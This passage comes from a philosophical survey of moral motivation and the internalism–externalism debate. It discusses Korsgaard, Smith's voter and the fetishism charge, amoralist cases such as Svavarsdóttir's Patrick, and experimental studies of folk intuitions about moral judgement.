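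This is reasonable to say of a man who grew up among gangsters and never asked himself why honour matters. It is less convincing for one who has asked and concluded that honour matters because it raises a few men above the rest. That answer satisfies him and gives his victims no weight. Korsgaard must say that he can't consistently stop there, but her only ground is the argument that nobody can value his own humanity without valuing other people's. Her reply to Cohen is therefore only as strong as her reply to the egoist, which relies on the same argument.

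Even if the argument succeeds, it is strange to say that the Mafioso had any obligation to kill. Suppose the code requires him to burn down a shop with the owner's family asleep upstairs, and he loses his nerve and drives home. On Korsgaard's account he has failed to meet an obligation, though he had a deeper obligation not to burn down the shop. He would probably feel that he had done wrong, just as Huck did when he protected Jim. But most of us think Huck was mistaken about what he owed Miss Watson, and the Mafioso seems mistaken in the same way.

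Even if Korsgaard's argument did persuade the Mafioso, he might spare the family only because killing them would be inconsistent with the value he sets on himself. In her reply, Korsgaard takes up the worry that her focus on identity makes moral motivation "unattractively egoistic". A defender can say that the nurse thinks about the bleeding patient, not about being a nurse. Her identity explains why the bleeding strikes her as a reason, much as Queloz says that our motivations move us without our having to think about them. This helps with the nurse, who was attending to the patient from the start, but the Mafioso comes to consider the family only through an argument about himself.

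If Korsgaard is right, the Mafioso is closer to being morally blind than Howard is. Howard understands what he has reason to do but doesn't do it, while the Mafioso does what he thinks he must without having understood what his own commitments imply.

### Wholehearted evil

Korsgaard's *Self-Constitution* (2009) ties morality to action itself. On this view, an action has to come from the whole person and not just from some impulse inside her, and she becomes a whole person in this sense by governing herself with principles. *Agency and Responsibility* sets out the central claim that Kant's imperatives are constitutive principles of agency, meaning that people make themselves into agents by following them. The hypothetical imperative requires us to take the means to our ends, and the categorical imperative requires us to act only on principles that we could will as universal laws. If that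 is true, everyone who acts is already committed to morality, so a sceptic who asks why he should be moral has already accepted the answer by acting.

*Agency and Responsibility* calls this too good to be true and argues that Korsgaard can have such a foundation for morality only by accepting serious problems. One obvious problem is that some evil people, as Archer describes them, feel as little conflict as saints do. Such a person can make plans, stick to them for years and resist every temptation to be kind. But if people can unify themselves only by following moral principles, he isn't unified. Nothing he does is then fully his own action, and it becomes hard to see whom we are blaming.

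Korsgaard replies that unity comes in degrees. A house with a leaking roof is a bad house, but it is still a house, and whoever built it was building. Likewise, a bad action is defective but still an action. She draws on Plato's *Republic*, which compares the soul to a city and bad people to badly governed cities. A single appetite has taken over Plato's tyrannical man, so he looks single-minded but doesn't govern himself at all.

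This allows for bad action and may describe some evil people well. Himmler may have been divided in this way, but Felix Landau, who felt no pity for the people he shot, shows little sign of it. Huck is deeply divided, and he is a better person for it. And if people become less unified as they become worse, a wholeheartedly evil agent is still impossible.

The best defence of Korsgaard distinguishes two kinds of rule that the categorical imperative might be. People must follow a constitutive rule to engage in an activity at all, while a regulative rule governs how they should behave in an activity they could carry on without following it. A liar, for example, has to follow grammar well enough for people to understand him, but he can break the rule against lying. As a constitutive rule, the categorical imperative might require only that an agent act on principles she can treat as laws for herself,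 rather than on each passing impulse. As a regulative rule, it forbids her to act on principles that couldn't be laws for everyone. On this reading, the Mafioso follows the constitutive rule but breaks the regulative one, so he is an autonomous agent and we can blame him however wholehearted he is.

This seems right about the Mafioso, but it weakens the answer to the sceptic. If a man can make himself an agent by living strictly by a code of honour, then being an agent doesn't by itself commit him to morality. Korsgaard would have to show that anyone who makes laws for himself must make laws that other people could share. The argument about humanity was supposed to show this, but it has the same weak point here as in the reply to Cohen.

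## Smith on the voter who changes his mind

Like Korsgaard, Michael Smith thinks a person who judges an act right and has no motivation to do it is irrational. In *The Moral Problem* he argues for this from a much more ordinary case than Howard's or the Mafioso's. A man has always voted for the libertarian party and believes he is right to. A friend then convinces him that he ought to vote for the social democrats instead. If he is a good and strong-willed person, Smith says, he will then want to vote for them.

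Smith's argument depends on the friend having changed the man's most fundamental values, not just his beliefs about the effects of taxes. If the man had always wanted poor people to do well, and had only learnt that the social democrats would do more for them, his old wish would explain why he now wants to vote for that party. Internalists and externalists could both accept that explanation.

### The charge of fetishism

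Smith's argument uses an ambiguity in phrases such as "she wants to do what is right". Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, explains it with an example from W. V. O. Quine. A man who says he wants a sloop may want a particular boat in the harbour, or he may just want some sloop or other. Similarly, a woman may want to keep a promise, feed her children and tell a friend the truth, all of which are in fact right, without thinking of them as right. This is a *de re* desire to do what is right. Or she may want to do whatever is right, under that description, even if she doesn't yet know what it is. This is a *de dicto* desire.

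The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When good and strong-willed people change their moral judgements, their motivation reliably changes to match.
2. Internalists can explain this by the content of the voter's new judgement. On Smith's view, the content of a moral judgement is such that any rational person who makes it is motivated to act on it.
3. Externalists think that a rational person could make the same judgement and not be motivated, so they need something else to explain the change. It can't be the voter's earlier desire to vote for the libertarians, since that would lead him to go on voting for them.
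4. The only thing left, according to Smith, is a standing desire to do whatever is right, so described. Together with the new judgement, it gives the voter a desire to vote for the social democrats.
5. But then he wants to vote for them only as a way of doing right. His other moral concerns would have the same source, so he would care about honesty, justice and his children's welfare only because it is right to care about them.
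6. Good people care about these things directly. Smith calls being moved only by the wish to do right "a fetish or moral vice", so externalists have misdescribed good people.

In the last step, Smith borrows from Bernard Williams, who imagines a man who can save only one of two people, one of them his wife. If the man thinks that she is his wife, and also that morality permits saving one's wife in such situations, he has had "one thought too many". Smith thinks the externalist's good person is similarly estranged from the people he helps.

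Carbonell (2013), in *De Dicto Desires and Morality as Fetish*, rejects the charge but explains why it has some force. If Americans learnt that they now had to drive on the left, they would do so without seeing anything good about the left. That is a sensible attitude to a rule of the road. But if a driver distracted by the new rule hits an animal, we expect her to care about the animal itself.

### Is it bad to want to do right?

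Lillehammer describes a woman who is tired of her husband and temporarily indifferent to his feelings. At a party, she meets someone charming and is tempted to have an affair. She judges that it would be wrong because of her husband's feelings, and her standing desire to do right stops her. It would no doubt be better if she cared about her husband that evening, but given that she doesn't, it is hard to see her desire to do right as a fault.

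Lillehammer also imagines a father who discovers that his son is a murderer. If the father goes to the police, his son will be executed. If he doesn't, his son will get away with it. The father judges that he ought to go, and goes. Lillehammer asks why a good man should need a direct desire to send his son to his death. This example seems weaker, because the father could be moved directly by concern for the victims or for justice, without wanting his son to die.

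Neither of these people has changed fundamental values, but neither has the man who saves his wife. Lillehammer points out that Smith's argument starts from a change in values, while his evidence that the desire to do right is a fetish comes from a case of settled concern. So Lillehammer describes someone who has always thought that morality demands little but comes to believe that he must give up everything he has, perhaps even his life. If only the desire to do right moves him at first, few of us would call him a fetishist.

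Carbonell thinks it may even be to his credit that his other desires are slow to change. Suppose he is devoted to painting watercolours and decides that he ought to give it up. If he stopped wanting to paint as soon as he decided this, we might doubt that he had ever been devoted to it. The desire to do right lets him stop painting while he still loves it.

The same desire can help people who don't yet know what is right. Carbonell describes a voter who has to decide whether to support a higher minimum wage and knows that economists who care about the poor disagree about it. She has no direct desire to vote either way, but she reads up on the subject because she wants to vote rightly. If she is unsure only about the policy's effects, her concern for the poor could explain her reading just as well. But she may also be unsure whether the needs of the poor matter more than employers' freedom,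 and concern for the poor won't make her consider that question fairly.

Smith's own voter is in this position while his friend argues with him. He takes seriously objections that threaten everything he has cared about in politics. A desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, would explain why he listens.

Smith can grant that such a desire is sometimes useful, because he objects to a person who has no other basic moral motive. But externalists needn't describe good people that way. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, an externalist, says moral motivation does come from a desire to be moral. In a commentary on her work, Wallace (2001) agrees with her that a person with this desire can also care directly about honesty, fairness and other people's welfare, and that someone who is first moved by the desire may later come to care about these things directly. Smith's voter might support the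 social democrats this year because he thinks he ought to, and in ten years because he can't bear the thought of families sleeping in cars.

Svavarsdóttir would reserve the word "fetish" for someone who holds everyone to rigorous standards and refuses to hear questions about them. The voter isn't like that, since he has just let a friend argue him out of his standards.

*Why De Dicto Desires Are Fetishistic* defends Smith with a different definition, taken from Wallace, on which a fetish is an interest in something that doesn't deserve it. On this view, rightness itself isn't a worthwhile goal. This is more plausible if "right" merely sums up the reasons for an act. Carbonell quotes Jonathan Dancy, who thinks calling an act right gives our verdict on the reasons and can't add another reason. But the woman at the party can still use the verdict. She has lost her feeling for the reasons behind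 it, but she remembers what they were and what they supported.

### Wanting to want it

James Dreier tries to explain why the voter's motivation changes without relying on a desire to do whatever is right. According to Zhang (2021) in *Motivational Internalism and the Second-Order Desire Explanation*, Dreier proposes that most people have a second-order desire, a desire about what to desire. They want to want to do what they judge to be right.

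In Dreier's example, David comes to think it right to stop using chimps in medical research. His second-order desire then gives him a desire to stop using them. From then on the new desire works by itself, and leads him to look for substitutes and to try to stop other researchers. He wants to free the chimps, with no condition that doing so be right.

This seems to avoid the charge of fetishism. Smith restated the charge in a 1996 reply to Alexander Miller, objecting that the externalist's good person wants to do each right act only as a means to doing right. David's desire isn't like that once he has it. It is less clear how he would lose it. Smith's voter acquires a wish to vote for the social democrats and also loses his wish to vote for the libertarians, or at least stops acting on it. If desires persist independently once a moral judgement has produced them, Dreier needs to explain why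 the old one doesn't persist too.

He could probably do so, since a person who wants his desires to match his judgements will presumably try to get rid of those that don't. So externalists seem to have at least one good explanation of the voter, and perhaps two.

### The practicality requirement

Smith's own explanation needs neither of these extra desires. It rests on what he calls the practicality requirement, the principle that if a person judges that it is right for her to act in a certain way in circumstances C, either she is motivated to act in that way in C or she is practically irrational. This is conditional internalism with rationality as the condition. Strandberg (2024), in *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments*, lists weakness of will, depression, apathy, addiction and compulsion among the forms of irrationality Smith has in mind.

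To explain why a moral judgement should have this effect, Smith analyses what the judgement is about. He thinks that if it is right for people to do something, they have a normative reason to do it. What a person has a normative reason to do is what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones. She also deliberates well, which includes imagining things properly, and her desires form a coherent and unified whole. So when the voter judges that it is right to vote for the social democrats, he believes that he would want himself to vote for them if he were fully rational. (The act must also be of a recognisably moral kind, for instance because it concerns people's flourishing or treats them with equal respect.)

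Smith then compares two people who share a belief of this kind, only one of whom has the matching desire. The other lacks a desire that he believes he would have if he were thinking better. Smith says that this alone makes the second person's state of mind less coherent, even if the belief is false. Since rational people tend towards coherence, the voter's desires change when his judgement does.

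The fully rational self in this analysis is an adviser, not a model to copy. Smith gives the example of a squash player who has suffered a humiliating defeat and badly wants to hit his opponent in the face with his racket. If he were fully rational, he would have no such urge and would walk over and shake hands. But if he tries that in his actual state, he will hit his opponent, so his fully rational self would want him to leave the court.

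Strandberg changes the example so that the player can shake hands without hitting anyone, though he probably won't manage it. The adviser would presumably still tell him to leave, but Strandberg thinks the player ought to shake hands and control himself. Perhaps both are true, in that he ought to shake hands peaceably but had better leave if he isn't going to. In that case, "what he has reason to do" may not have the single meaning that Smith's analysis gives it.

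Smith's analysis is meant to let him keep all three claims of the inconsistent triad. The voter's judgement is a belief about a matter of fact: what he would want if he were fully rational. The judgement motivates him if he is rational, because he would be incoherent if he held the belief but lacked the desire. His motivation still comes from a desire, as Humeans say it must. That desire is distinct from the belief, since an irrational man could have the belief without it.

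### Bad moral judgements

The practicality requirement applies to every moral judgement, however bad. If somebody comes to think that morality requires us to drown handicapped babies but feels no inclination to do it, he is practically irrational on Smith's account. Lillehammer finds this hard to accept, and says that a man motivated to follow his moral judgements whatever they were would have a moral fetish of his own. Huck Finn did feel some pull towards turning Jim in, and on Smith's view he would have been irrational if he hadn't.

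In a related objection, Strandberg argues that rationality, as Smith describes it, seems to require people to have the desires they would have if their desires were coherent, and also those they *believe* they would have in that case. These two requirements can conflict when the belief is false. If the voter's friend persuades him of such a false belief, he may bring his desires into line with it and end up further from what he would want if he were fully rational.

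According to Lillehammer, Smith withdrew the claim that people necessarily have a normative reason to act on their judgements about what is rational, but still held that they "rationally should" act on them. Lillehammer can't see what this "should" means. More recently, Smith has called the link between these beliefs and desires a wide-scope requirement, which forbids a combination of attitudes without settling which one to give up. The man who thinks he should drown babies can become coherent by giving up that belief, and that is obviously what he should do. Huck could likewise have given up his belief that he was robbing Miss Watson.

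If so, Lillehammer's objection is much weaker, but the voter becomes harder to explain, because he could restore coherence either by changing his desires to fit his new judgement or by returning to his old judgement to fit his desires. Smith can say that the voter still finds his friend's arguments convincing and can't drop a belief that seems well supported. This is plausible in his case, although people sometimes talk themselves out of a moral conclusion because they don't want to act on it.

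Lillehammer would replace the practicality requirement with a weaker principle, on which it is irrational not to be motivated by one's moral judgement only if one really has a reason to do what one judges right. He describes a good person as someone for whom it is rational to act on her moral judgements, so her motivation follows them as reliably as Smith says. But Wallace, following T. M. Scanlon, points out that a person can ignore a reason without being irrational if she doesn't accept that she has it. Someone who sees no reason to save for retirement is probably imprudent rather than irrational. The same could be true of someone who judges an act right and has a reason to do it, but doesn't think its being right gives her one. Wallace thinks such a person is possible, but Smith's analysis rules her out, because on his view she can't judge the act right without believing she has a reason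 to do it.

### Would rational people agree?

So far Smith has told us what the voter believes, but not whether that belief could be true. Two people might want different things even if both were fully rational. Williams accepts this, but Smith can't, because what is right would then depend on the desires each of us happened to start with, and morality wouldn't be objective. So he holds that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in the same circumstances.

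Agreement among everyone alive would not be enough either. Smith imagines that everybody in the world wants only that there be as much pleasure as possible. Their agreement would still be an accident, and people elsewhere might have wanted something else. Only agreement among all possible beings whose desires are immune to rational criticism would rule out this kind of accident.

This is a demanding requirement. If a man like Williams's cruel husband could be fully rational and still not care how his wife felt, Williams would conclude only that this man has no reason to be kinder. Smith's analysis would imply that nobody has a moral reason to be kind to his wife, at least if the reason is supposed to rest on a desire that all rational beings share. Smith accepts the general point, and says that without convergence, all our talk of moral obligation rests on a false presupposition.

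In *The Moral Problem*, Smith expected that as religious influence declined and people became better at critical thinking, moral arguments would bring them closer to agreement, and that ideal reasoners would agree completely. He now thinks this attempt to vindicate morality fails because of a problem Kelly and McGrath raised in 2010. Smith illustrates it with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Each carefully considers the other's premises, finds grounds for rejecting them, and arrives at a coherent set of beliefs and desires. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, and Shcanlon a contractualist, who thinks morality depends on principles people could agree on.

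Smith can't say that the better reasoner of the two is the one who started from true premises, because he meant to use the agreement of ideal reasoners to show that there are moral truths. In the book he said that those who hold out against agreement are guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he couldn't identify either fault without assuming which conclusions ideal reasoners would reach.

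The voter and his friend could easily have been Shinger and Shcanlon. If the voter had been a better debater, they might both have gone home with their political views intact and equally coherent. Even without convergence, the voter's new judgement could still move him, because he only needs to believe that he would want to vote for the social democrats if he were fully rational. If Smith's account of coherence is right, moral judgements could still motivate rational people even if all those judgements were false.

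Smith has since tried another argument for convergence, based on the nature of agency. He argues that an ideal agent does what he has most reason to do, and would still do so if circumstances were different. Weakness of will can prevent this, so an ideal agent needs self-control. Other people can also prevent it, and so can his own present desires, if they ruin his chances of doing what he will later have reason to do. Smith proposes that all ideal agents want everyone to be able to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires, and want not to interfere with other people's use of these abilities. If so, any agent who lacks these desires is open to rational criticism.

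The difficulty is that your desire not to interfere with me protects me from interference, but my own restraint towards you may do nothing to make me safer. A tyrant with a loyal bodyguard might be as secure in his plans as anyone. Smith answers that ideal agents live among other ideal agents, so each is safe because of the others' goodwill. But it isn't obvious why someone's merits as an agent should depend on how good his neighbours are. Like Korsgaard, Smith is trying to derive what an agent owes other people from what an agent needs, and this still looks like the hardest step.

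### What has to be there already

Suppose the landlord honestly believed that custom entitled him to keep every deposit, until a friend convinced him that keeping this one is wrong. According to unconditional internalists, he must now have some motivation to pay the tenant back, though it may be too weak to make him do it. According to Smith, he will have that motivation if he is rational, which requires that he already be disposed to bring his desires into line with his beliefs about what he would want if he were thinking well. Externalists say he will be motivated only if he already wants to do right, wants to have the desires that fit his judgements, or happens to be someone whose moral beliefs produce desires. On their view, if none of these is true of him, he can accept what his friend said and still keep the money without being irrational.

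Zhang argues that there is no real difference between Smith's view and Dreier's. A traveller who wants to take the bus to work, the train to nearby cities and a plane abroad has a more unified set of desires if she also wants cheap and convenient transport in general. In the same way, Zhang suggests, wanting to want what one judges right would unify a person's desires to keep promises, treat friends well and avoid hurting people. If rationality requires us to unify our desires, it requires this second-order desire, which would make Dreier a conditional internalist.

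But a person with no moral desires has nothing for the second-order desire to unify. Zhang considers this worry and replies that it would be too demanding to assume that someone deliberating about morality can't have various moral desires. Externalists need only the weaker claim that a rational person *might* have none, and Zhang's argument doesn't rule that out.

The voter example can't settle the dispute, because Smith stipulates that the voter is good and strong-willed. Lillehammer notes that externalists may say we call people good and strong-willed only if their motivation reliably follows their moral judgements. In that case, before his friend began to speak, the voter already had whatever externalists think he needs for a moral judgement to motivate him.

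Sometimes a person whose moral views are mistaken already has the motive he needs to act rightly. If someone had persuaded Huck that slavery was wrong, Huck wouldn't have needed a new desire in order to protect Jim. He was already protecting Jim, so the argument would only have eased his conscience.

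## The amoralist, who judges sincerely and does not care

Externalists can describe a person whose moral judgements never move him at all, and ask internalists what is wrong with the description. Unlike the example of Smith's voter, this challenge doesn't require anyone to change his mind.

David Brink makes the best-known argument of this kind in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989). His sceptic grants that we have moral knowledge and asks why we should care, whereas some sceptics doubt that there are moral facts or that anyone knows them. Shields (2016), in *Moral internalism, amoralist skepticism and the factivity effect*, quotes Brink's definition of the amoralist as someone who "recognizes the existence of moral considerations and remains unmoved".

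We seem to understand the question "I know it's wrong, but why should I care?" and to have no trouble imagining someone who asks it sincerely. If the concept of a moral judgement guaranteed some motivation, the question would be confused, and an amoralist would be as impossible as a married bachelor. Brink therefore concludes that the tie between judgement and motivation isn't conceptual, however reliable it may be in practice.

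Asking "Why should I care about doing right?" proves rather little against internalism, since a person who feels a slight pull towards doing right can ask it too. The real difficulty is the amoralist, who feels no pull at all. An internalist can reply that we only seem to conceive of him. Most people who hear about a village barber who shaves all and only the men who don't shave themselves find nothing odd in the story until somebody asks who shaves the barber. Trying to answer exposes a contradiction, and an internalist needs to show a similar one in the description of the amoralist.

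### Patrick

Sigrún Svavarsdóttir describes an amoralist in more detail in a 1999 paper. Virginia has risked her social position to help a stranger who is being politically persecuted. She meets Patrick, who could help without any apparent risk, and appeals to his compassion. He tells her wearily that he isn't inclined to concern himself with strangers. She then says that he has a moral obligation to help and that the injustice is enormous. Patrick readily agrees, but he can't be bothered. He says the sacrifice isn't really the issue, and he never shows any regret.

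Svavarsdóttir also describes Patrick as brave, independent-minded, and honest to the point of cruelty, with nothing to gain by misleading Virginia. When prodded, he will discuss moral questions intelligently and at length, but he usually ends by saying that he gave up trying to live by moral standards long ago.

An internalist can say that Patrick doesn't mean what he says, or that he does have a motive to help but, as Wallace puts it, one that is never strong enough to show in his behaviour. Such a motive is hard to rule out, but it is also hard to see why we should believe in it when Patrick could help so easily. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the collection *Motivational Internalism*, Nick Zangwill compares an internalist strategy to the first-year student's insistence that deep down we are all selfish. The comparison seems fair when an internalist posits a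 hidden motive in Patrick just because the theory needs one.

Svavarsdóttir argues only that Patrick's being sincere and unmoved is one reasonable explanation of his behaviour, and that anyone who excludes a reasonable explanation in advance has to justify doing so. The burden of proof is on internalists because they have to exclude this one whatever further evidence turns up, while externalists can allow that some people in Patrick's position are unmoved, some are insincere and others have weak motives. As John Skorupski quotes her, the internalism she rejects already makes an exception for people with general motivational disorders. Patrick doesn't seem to have one, so her argument also threatens this conditional form of internalism.

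Bromwich (2013), in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, answers by imagining Patrick's twin sister, Patricia. When Virginia tells her about the obligation, Patricia agrees and helps. An internalist can say that her judgement necessarily motivated her, or can allow that she also had a separate desire to be moral. An externalist has to rule out the first explanation, so Bromwich holds that the burden now falls on externalists.

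The twins aren't quite parallel, though. An externalist such as Shafer-Landau can agree that Patricia's moral belief moved her without the help of any other desire. He only has to deny that it would have moved everyone who held it, and Patricia's case can't settle that. Internalists, by contrast, have to reject a description of Patrick himself. Still, a principle about the burden of proof can't settle much, because internalists do offer reasons for their view. A commentary on Svavarsdóttir's paper objects that we should judge theories by their general explanatory power and not piecemeal. That seems right, so internalists have to say what Patrick is doing when he agrees with Virginia.

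### "Wrong" in inverted commas

R. M. Hare answered in *The Language of Morals* (1952) that an amoralist uses moral words in inverted commas. When the amoralist says that an act is wrong, he means that it is what people call "wrong". He is reporting other people's standards without accepting them himself. A guest at a formal dinner may likewise say that it's "incorrect" to pass the port to the right, though he thinks the rule is silly and would happily break it.

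No doubt some people talk about morality this way, and the landlord who kept his tenant's deposit may be one of them. But this account doesn't fit someone who disagrees with everyone else, or Patrick, who forms his own views on controversial policies, where there is no common opinion to report.

Richard Joyce takes a more extreme example from the Marquis de Sade. Eugenie has had a good upbringing and is unusually sensitive to moral distinctions, but a pair of libertines corrupt her. She still calls charity good and licentiousness wicked, but now the good repels her and the wicked attracts her. If everyone else came to think some pleasure was permissible, and she thought they were mistaken, she would still want it.

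Bromwich doubts that human beings are ever like Eugenie, and Scarre would presumably agree, since it is hard to make sense of someone who is attracted to wickedness for its own sake. But we can change the story so that after her corruption Eugenie doesn't care whether an act is right or wrong, though her moral judgments are still her own.

Hare might say that Eugenie is reporting what her teachers would have said, or what a morally sensitive person would say. But to do this in new cases, she would have to know what such a person looks for and why it counts against an act. Then it is no longer obvious how she differs from someone who really judges, except that she isn't moved.

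### The blind woman's colour words

Michael Smith thinks that mastering moral words requires having the right motivation, so an amoralist, however reliable her verdicts, is at best trying to make a moral judgement and failing. He compares this with the case of a person who has been blind from birth but has a reliable method of using colour words. She might, for example, sort tomatoes with a device that vibrates one way for red and another for green. Many theorists would still deny that she has mastered the word "red", because mastery partly consists in being able to have the right visual experiences under suitable conditions.

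If we accept its claim about colour, the comparison shows that a person can apply a word reliably without fully understanding it. But it doesn't show that fully understanding "wrong" requires being motivated. An externalist could instead compare "wrong" to "poisonous", which a toxicologist can master without having any aversion to poison, or to "ungrammatical", which a man who has stopped caring about grammar can still understand. Saying that "wrong" works like "red" and not like "poisonous" assumes what the two sides disagree about. Smith's charge of fetishism is a separate argument, which the colour comparison doesn't strengthen.

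The blind woman's case also differs from Patrick's in that we can say what she lacks without a theory about the word "red". She doesn't know what red things look like, and she would find out if she gained her sight. It's harder to say what Patrick would find out if he began to care about strangers. McDowell might answer that Patrick would see their plight as calling for his help, but Patrick already agrees that it does. If he has missed some further way of seeing it, someone needs to describe it without simply saying that it would have moved him.

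Smith's comparison is also less suited to people who were once moved by their moral judgments. A man who loses his sight at forty still knows what red is. Eugenie cared about right and wrong before her corruption, so even if people need motivation to learn moral words, she has had it. At most, the comparison counts against an amoralist who never cared at all.

### Albert's sofas

Bromwich tries not to rely on a comparison between moral words and colour words. She thinks a counterexample to internalism must be both plausible and incompatible with it. It's plausible that someone could apply moral words correctly and be unmoved, but internalists can accept this, because they deny only that such a person understands what he says. According to Bromwich, externalists assume that anyone who mostly applies a concept correctly understands it.

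Bromwich challenges this assumption with an example borrowed from Tyler Burge. A man she calls Albert picks out sofas as well as anyone, but he has come to believe that they are works of art or religious objects and that most would collapse under any considerable weight. He thinks our memories of sitting on them are delusions. Albert denies something essential about sofas, so Bromwich concludes that he doesn't understand the concept, although he applies it correctly. The example doesn't depend on morality, so it can't beg the question in favour of internalism.

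An obvious difference is that Albert says very strange things about sofas, while an amoralist may say nothing strange about morality. Bromwich replies that she isn't trying to explain what is wrong with the amoralist, and needs only to show that correct application and understanding don't always go together.

She does show this, but externalists needn't rely on such a low standard of understanding. Burge himself describes a higher one. The most competent speakers can draw distinctions, make a word's meaning more precise, and challenge proposed definitions with counterexamples that other competent speakers accept on reflection. We can test for this mastery without asking whether a person is moved. Albert fails the test because other speakers would reject his account of sofas, but Patrick could pass it. He could tell Virginia why an obligation isn't the same as a favour, notice when she is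 inconsistent, and change his mind when she produces a better argument. An internalist can also require that he be moved, but then the test is no longer independent of motivation.

Bromwich also considers why a lack of motivation should count against a judgement. She says that internalists can appeal to their other commitments, such as expressivism or the anti-Humean view of moral belief, without begging the question, because neither follows from internalism. This is correct but incomplete. Many expressivists accept their view because of internalism, so they can't then use expressivism to defend internalism against the amoralist unless they have other evidence for one of the two.

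Bromwich concludes that the amoralist gives internalists no reason to retreat even to a conditional form of their thesis. She shows that describing an amoralist doesn't refute internalism, but her argument gives no reason to think that such a person is impossible. If someone can pass every test of understanding that doesn't involve motivation, it seems more natural to say that he understands.

*The Externalist and the Amoralist* raises the opposite worry, that it is mysterious what a person's belief that something is good could amount to if she doesn't care about it at all. She may seem no different from someone who lacks the belief. But a man who thought that helping strangers was optional would argue with Virginia, and Patrick doesn't. Patrick could also advise her about which of two strangers has the stronger claim, and would think her a hypocrite if she helped neither. His belief affects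 much of what he says and thinks, though not whether he helps.

### Amoralists in a community that cares

Deferred internalists can grant that Patrick is possible. According to communal internalism, one form of their view, his judgements count as moral judgements because he belongs to a society of people like Virginia, whose moral judgements generally motivate them. On this view, there could be one amoralist or several, but not a society that had only ever contained amoralists.

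This seems more plausible than ruling out Patrick. Suppose explorers find an island where people use two words to sort acts into two classes, and nobody has ever felt any inclination to avoid acts of either class, to reproach anyone for them or to teach children not to do them. The explorers would have little reason to translate either word as "wrong", even if it applied to all the acts we call wrong.

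But communal internalists have to say what happens when a community loses its moral motivation. If an epidemic left everyone in Virginia's town as indifferent as Patrick, their judgements would surely not stop being moral judgements overnight. A defender can answer that their past motivation is enough, but then the view is mainly about how people acquire moral concepts, and externalists can accept much of it. The view also gives little support to the idea that motivation is part of each person's moral judgement, because it allows Patrick to judge sincerely even if only other people are motivated.

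### Asking people who aren't philosophers

Internalists and externalists each say that their own view of the amoralist is the natural one. In a survey of 102 metaethicists, 45 accepted or leaned towards internalism and 37 preferred externalism. Because philosophers' theories may influence how they judge such cases, several researchers have asked non-philosophers about them.

In 2002, Shaun Nichols described to 26 undergraduates a psychopathic criminal named John, who has normal intelligence and has hurt and killed people for their money. John says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. Nichols asked the students whether John really understands that it is wrong, and 85 per cent said yes.

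In *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2014) put exactly the same question to 93 people online, and only 48 per cent said yes. They point out that the story doesn't rule out John having a weak motive, and that readers may credit him with understanding because they want to hold him responsible for murder.

Strandberg and Björklund, in *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?* (2013), tried to rule out weak motives. They told 176 people, nearly all of them students, about Anna, who watches a television programme about famine in Sudan and is "not motivated at all, not to any extent" to give money. They asked whether it could be the case that she thinks she is morally required to give. In this simplest version, 76 per cent said it could, and 79 per cent said so when told that Anna was mentally healthy. If people accepted conditional internalism,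 the version with the healthy Anna should have received the fewest yes answers.

The exception was the case in which Anna was a psychopath, where only 42 per cent thought she could hold the judgement. People who had studied some philosophy were split almost equally, while most of those who hadn't said she could not. Most of this second group accepted that Anna could hold the judgement in the other cases where she was unmotivated, so Strandberg and Björklund suggest that they thought a person without empathy couldn't make moral judgements at all.

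They also tested communal internalism. When asked about a society in which nobody is ever motivated to give to the starving, 72 per cent of respondents said its citizens could still think they were required to give. People in such a society might be motivated by their other moral judgements, so a further study described a society in which nobody was moved by any moral judgement, and 81 per cent gave the same answer. That goes against the explorers' likely verdict, though respondents may have imagined people who otherwise resembled themselves.

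Strandberg and Björklund also worked on the study by Björnsson and colleagues, which points the other way. In its main story, Anna chooses between two identical phones at the same price. If she takes the left one, $20 will go to starving children. She classes not taking it as "morally wrong" but hasn't "the slightest impulse or desire" to take it, because she lacks empathy. This is a good test because she gains nothing by doing wrong, so even a weak moral motive would have nothing to overcome. Three separate groups of about 80 people each answered a different version of the question. In the first, 76 per cent said that Anna *understands* that it is wrong not to choose the left phone. In the other two, only 46 per cent said that she *believes* it and 49 per cent that she *herself thinks* it. American students were also more likely to say that she understands it (50 per cent) than that she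 believes it (34 per cent).

Other versions changed the explanation for Anna's behaviour:

| Why Anna doesn't choose the charitable phone | "Understands" | "Believes" |
|---|---|---|
| She is never moved by such thoughts, and the story doesn't say why | 55% | 36% |
| She lacks empathy | 76% | 46% |
| She calls acts "wrong" only because other people do, and is never moved | 51% | 45% |
| A personal crisis has left her listless | 81% | 70% |
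| She is moved, but prefers the other phone's colour | 85% | 80% |

Björnsson and colleagues think these answers suggest that most people have a broadly internalist idea of moral belief. They also give the apparently externalist answers less weight, because people were about as willing to say Anna had a belief when she was only going by other people's usage. When they asked in that case whether she *herself thinks* it wrong, the share who said yes fell to 20 per cent.

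However, they asked whether Anna does believe that the act is wrong, while internalists claim that a wholly unmoved person couldn't believe it. Someone can answer no because Anna's indifference is good evidence that she doesn't believe it, without thinking that such indifference makes belief impossible. Björnsson and colleagues tried to prevent this by stressing that Anna classifies acts as other people do, but the answers in the table are still roughly what we would expect if people were weighing evidence. Listlessness explains why a belief might have no effect, so more people say that the listless Anna has one. Strandberg and Björklund asked whether Anna *could* think she was required to give, which is closer to what internalists deny.

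### Knowing, believing and believing "on some level"

Shields finds the same difference between "understands" and "believes" in other stories. He also tests whether people are crediting the amoralist only with knowing what others call wrong. In one story, Jane agrees with a friend that it is wrong to end her pregnancy just to avoid parenthood, says she doesn't care, and goes ahead. Both women have acknowledged that there is no consensus, so Jane can't merely be reporting one. Saying that Jane "understands" that the act is wrong implies that it is wrong, so Shields counted only respondents who thought it was. That left 77 of 400 for this story and a similar one about marijuana. They still tended to say that the amoralist understood that the act was wrong but did not believe it.

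Most philosophers think that nobody can know something without believing it, so neither internalists nor externalists can simply adopt the majority answer that Jane knows she is doing wrong but doesn't believe it.

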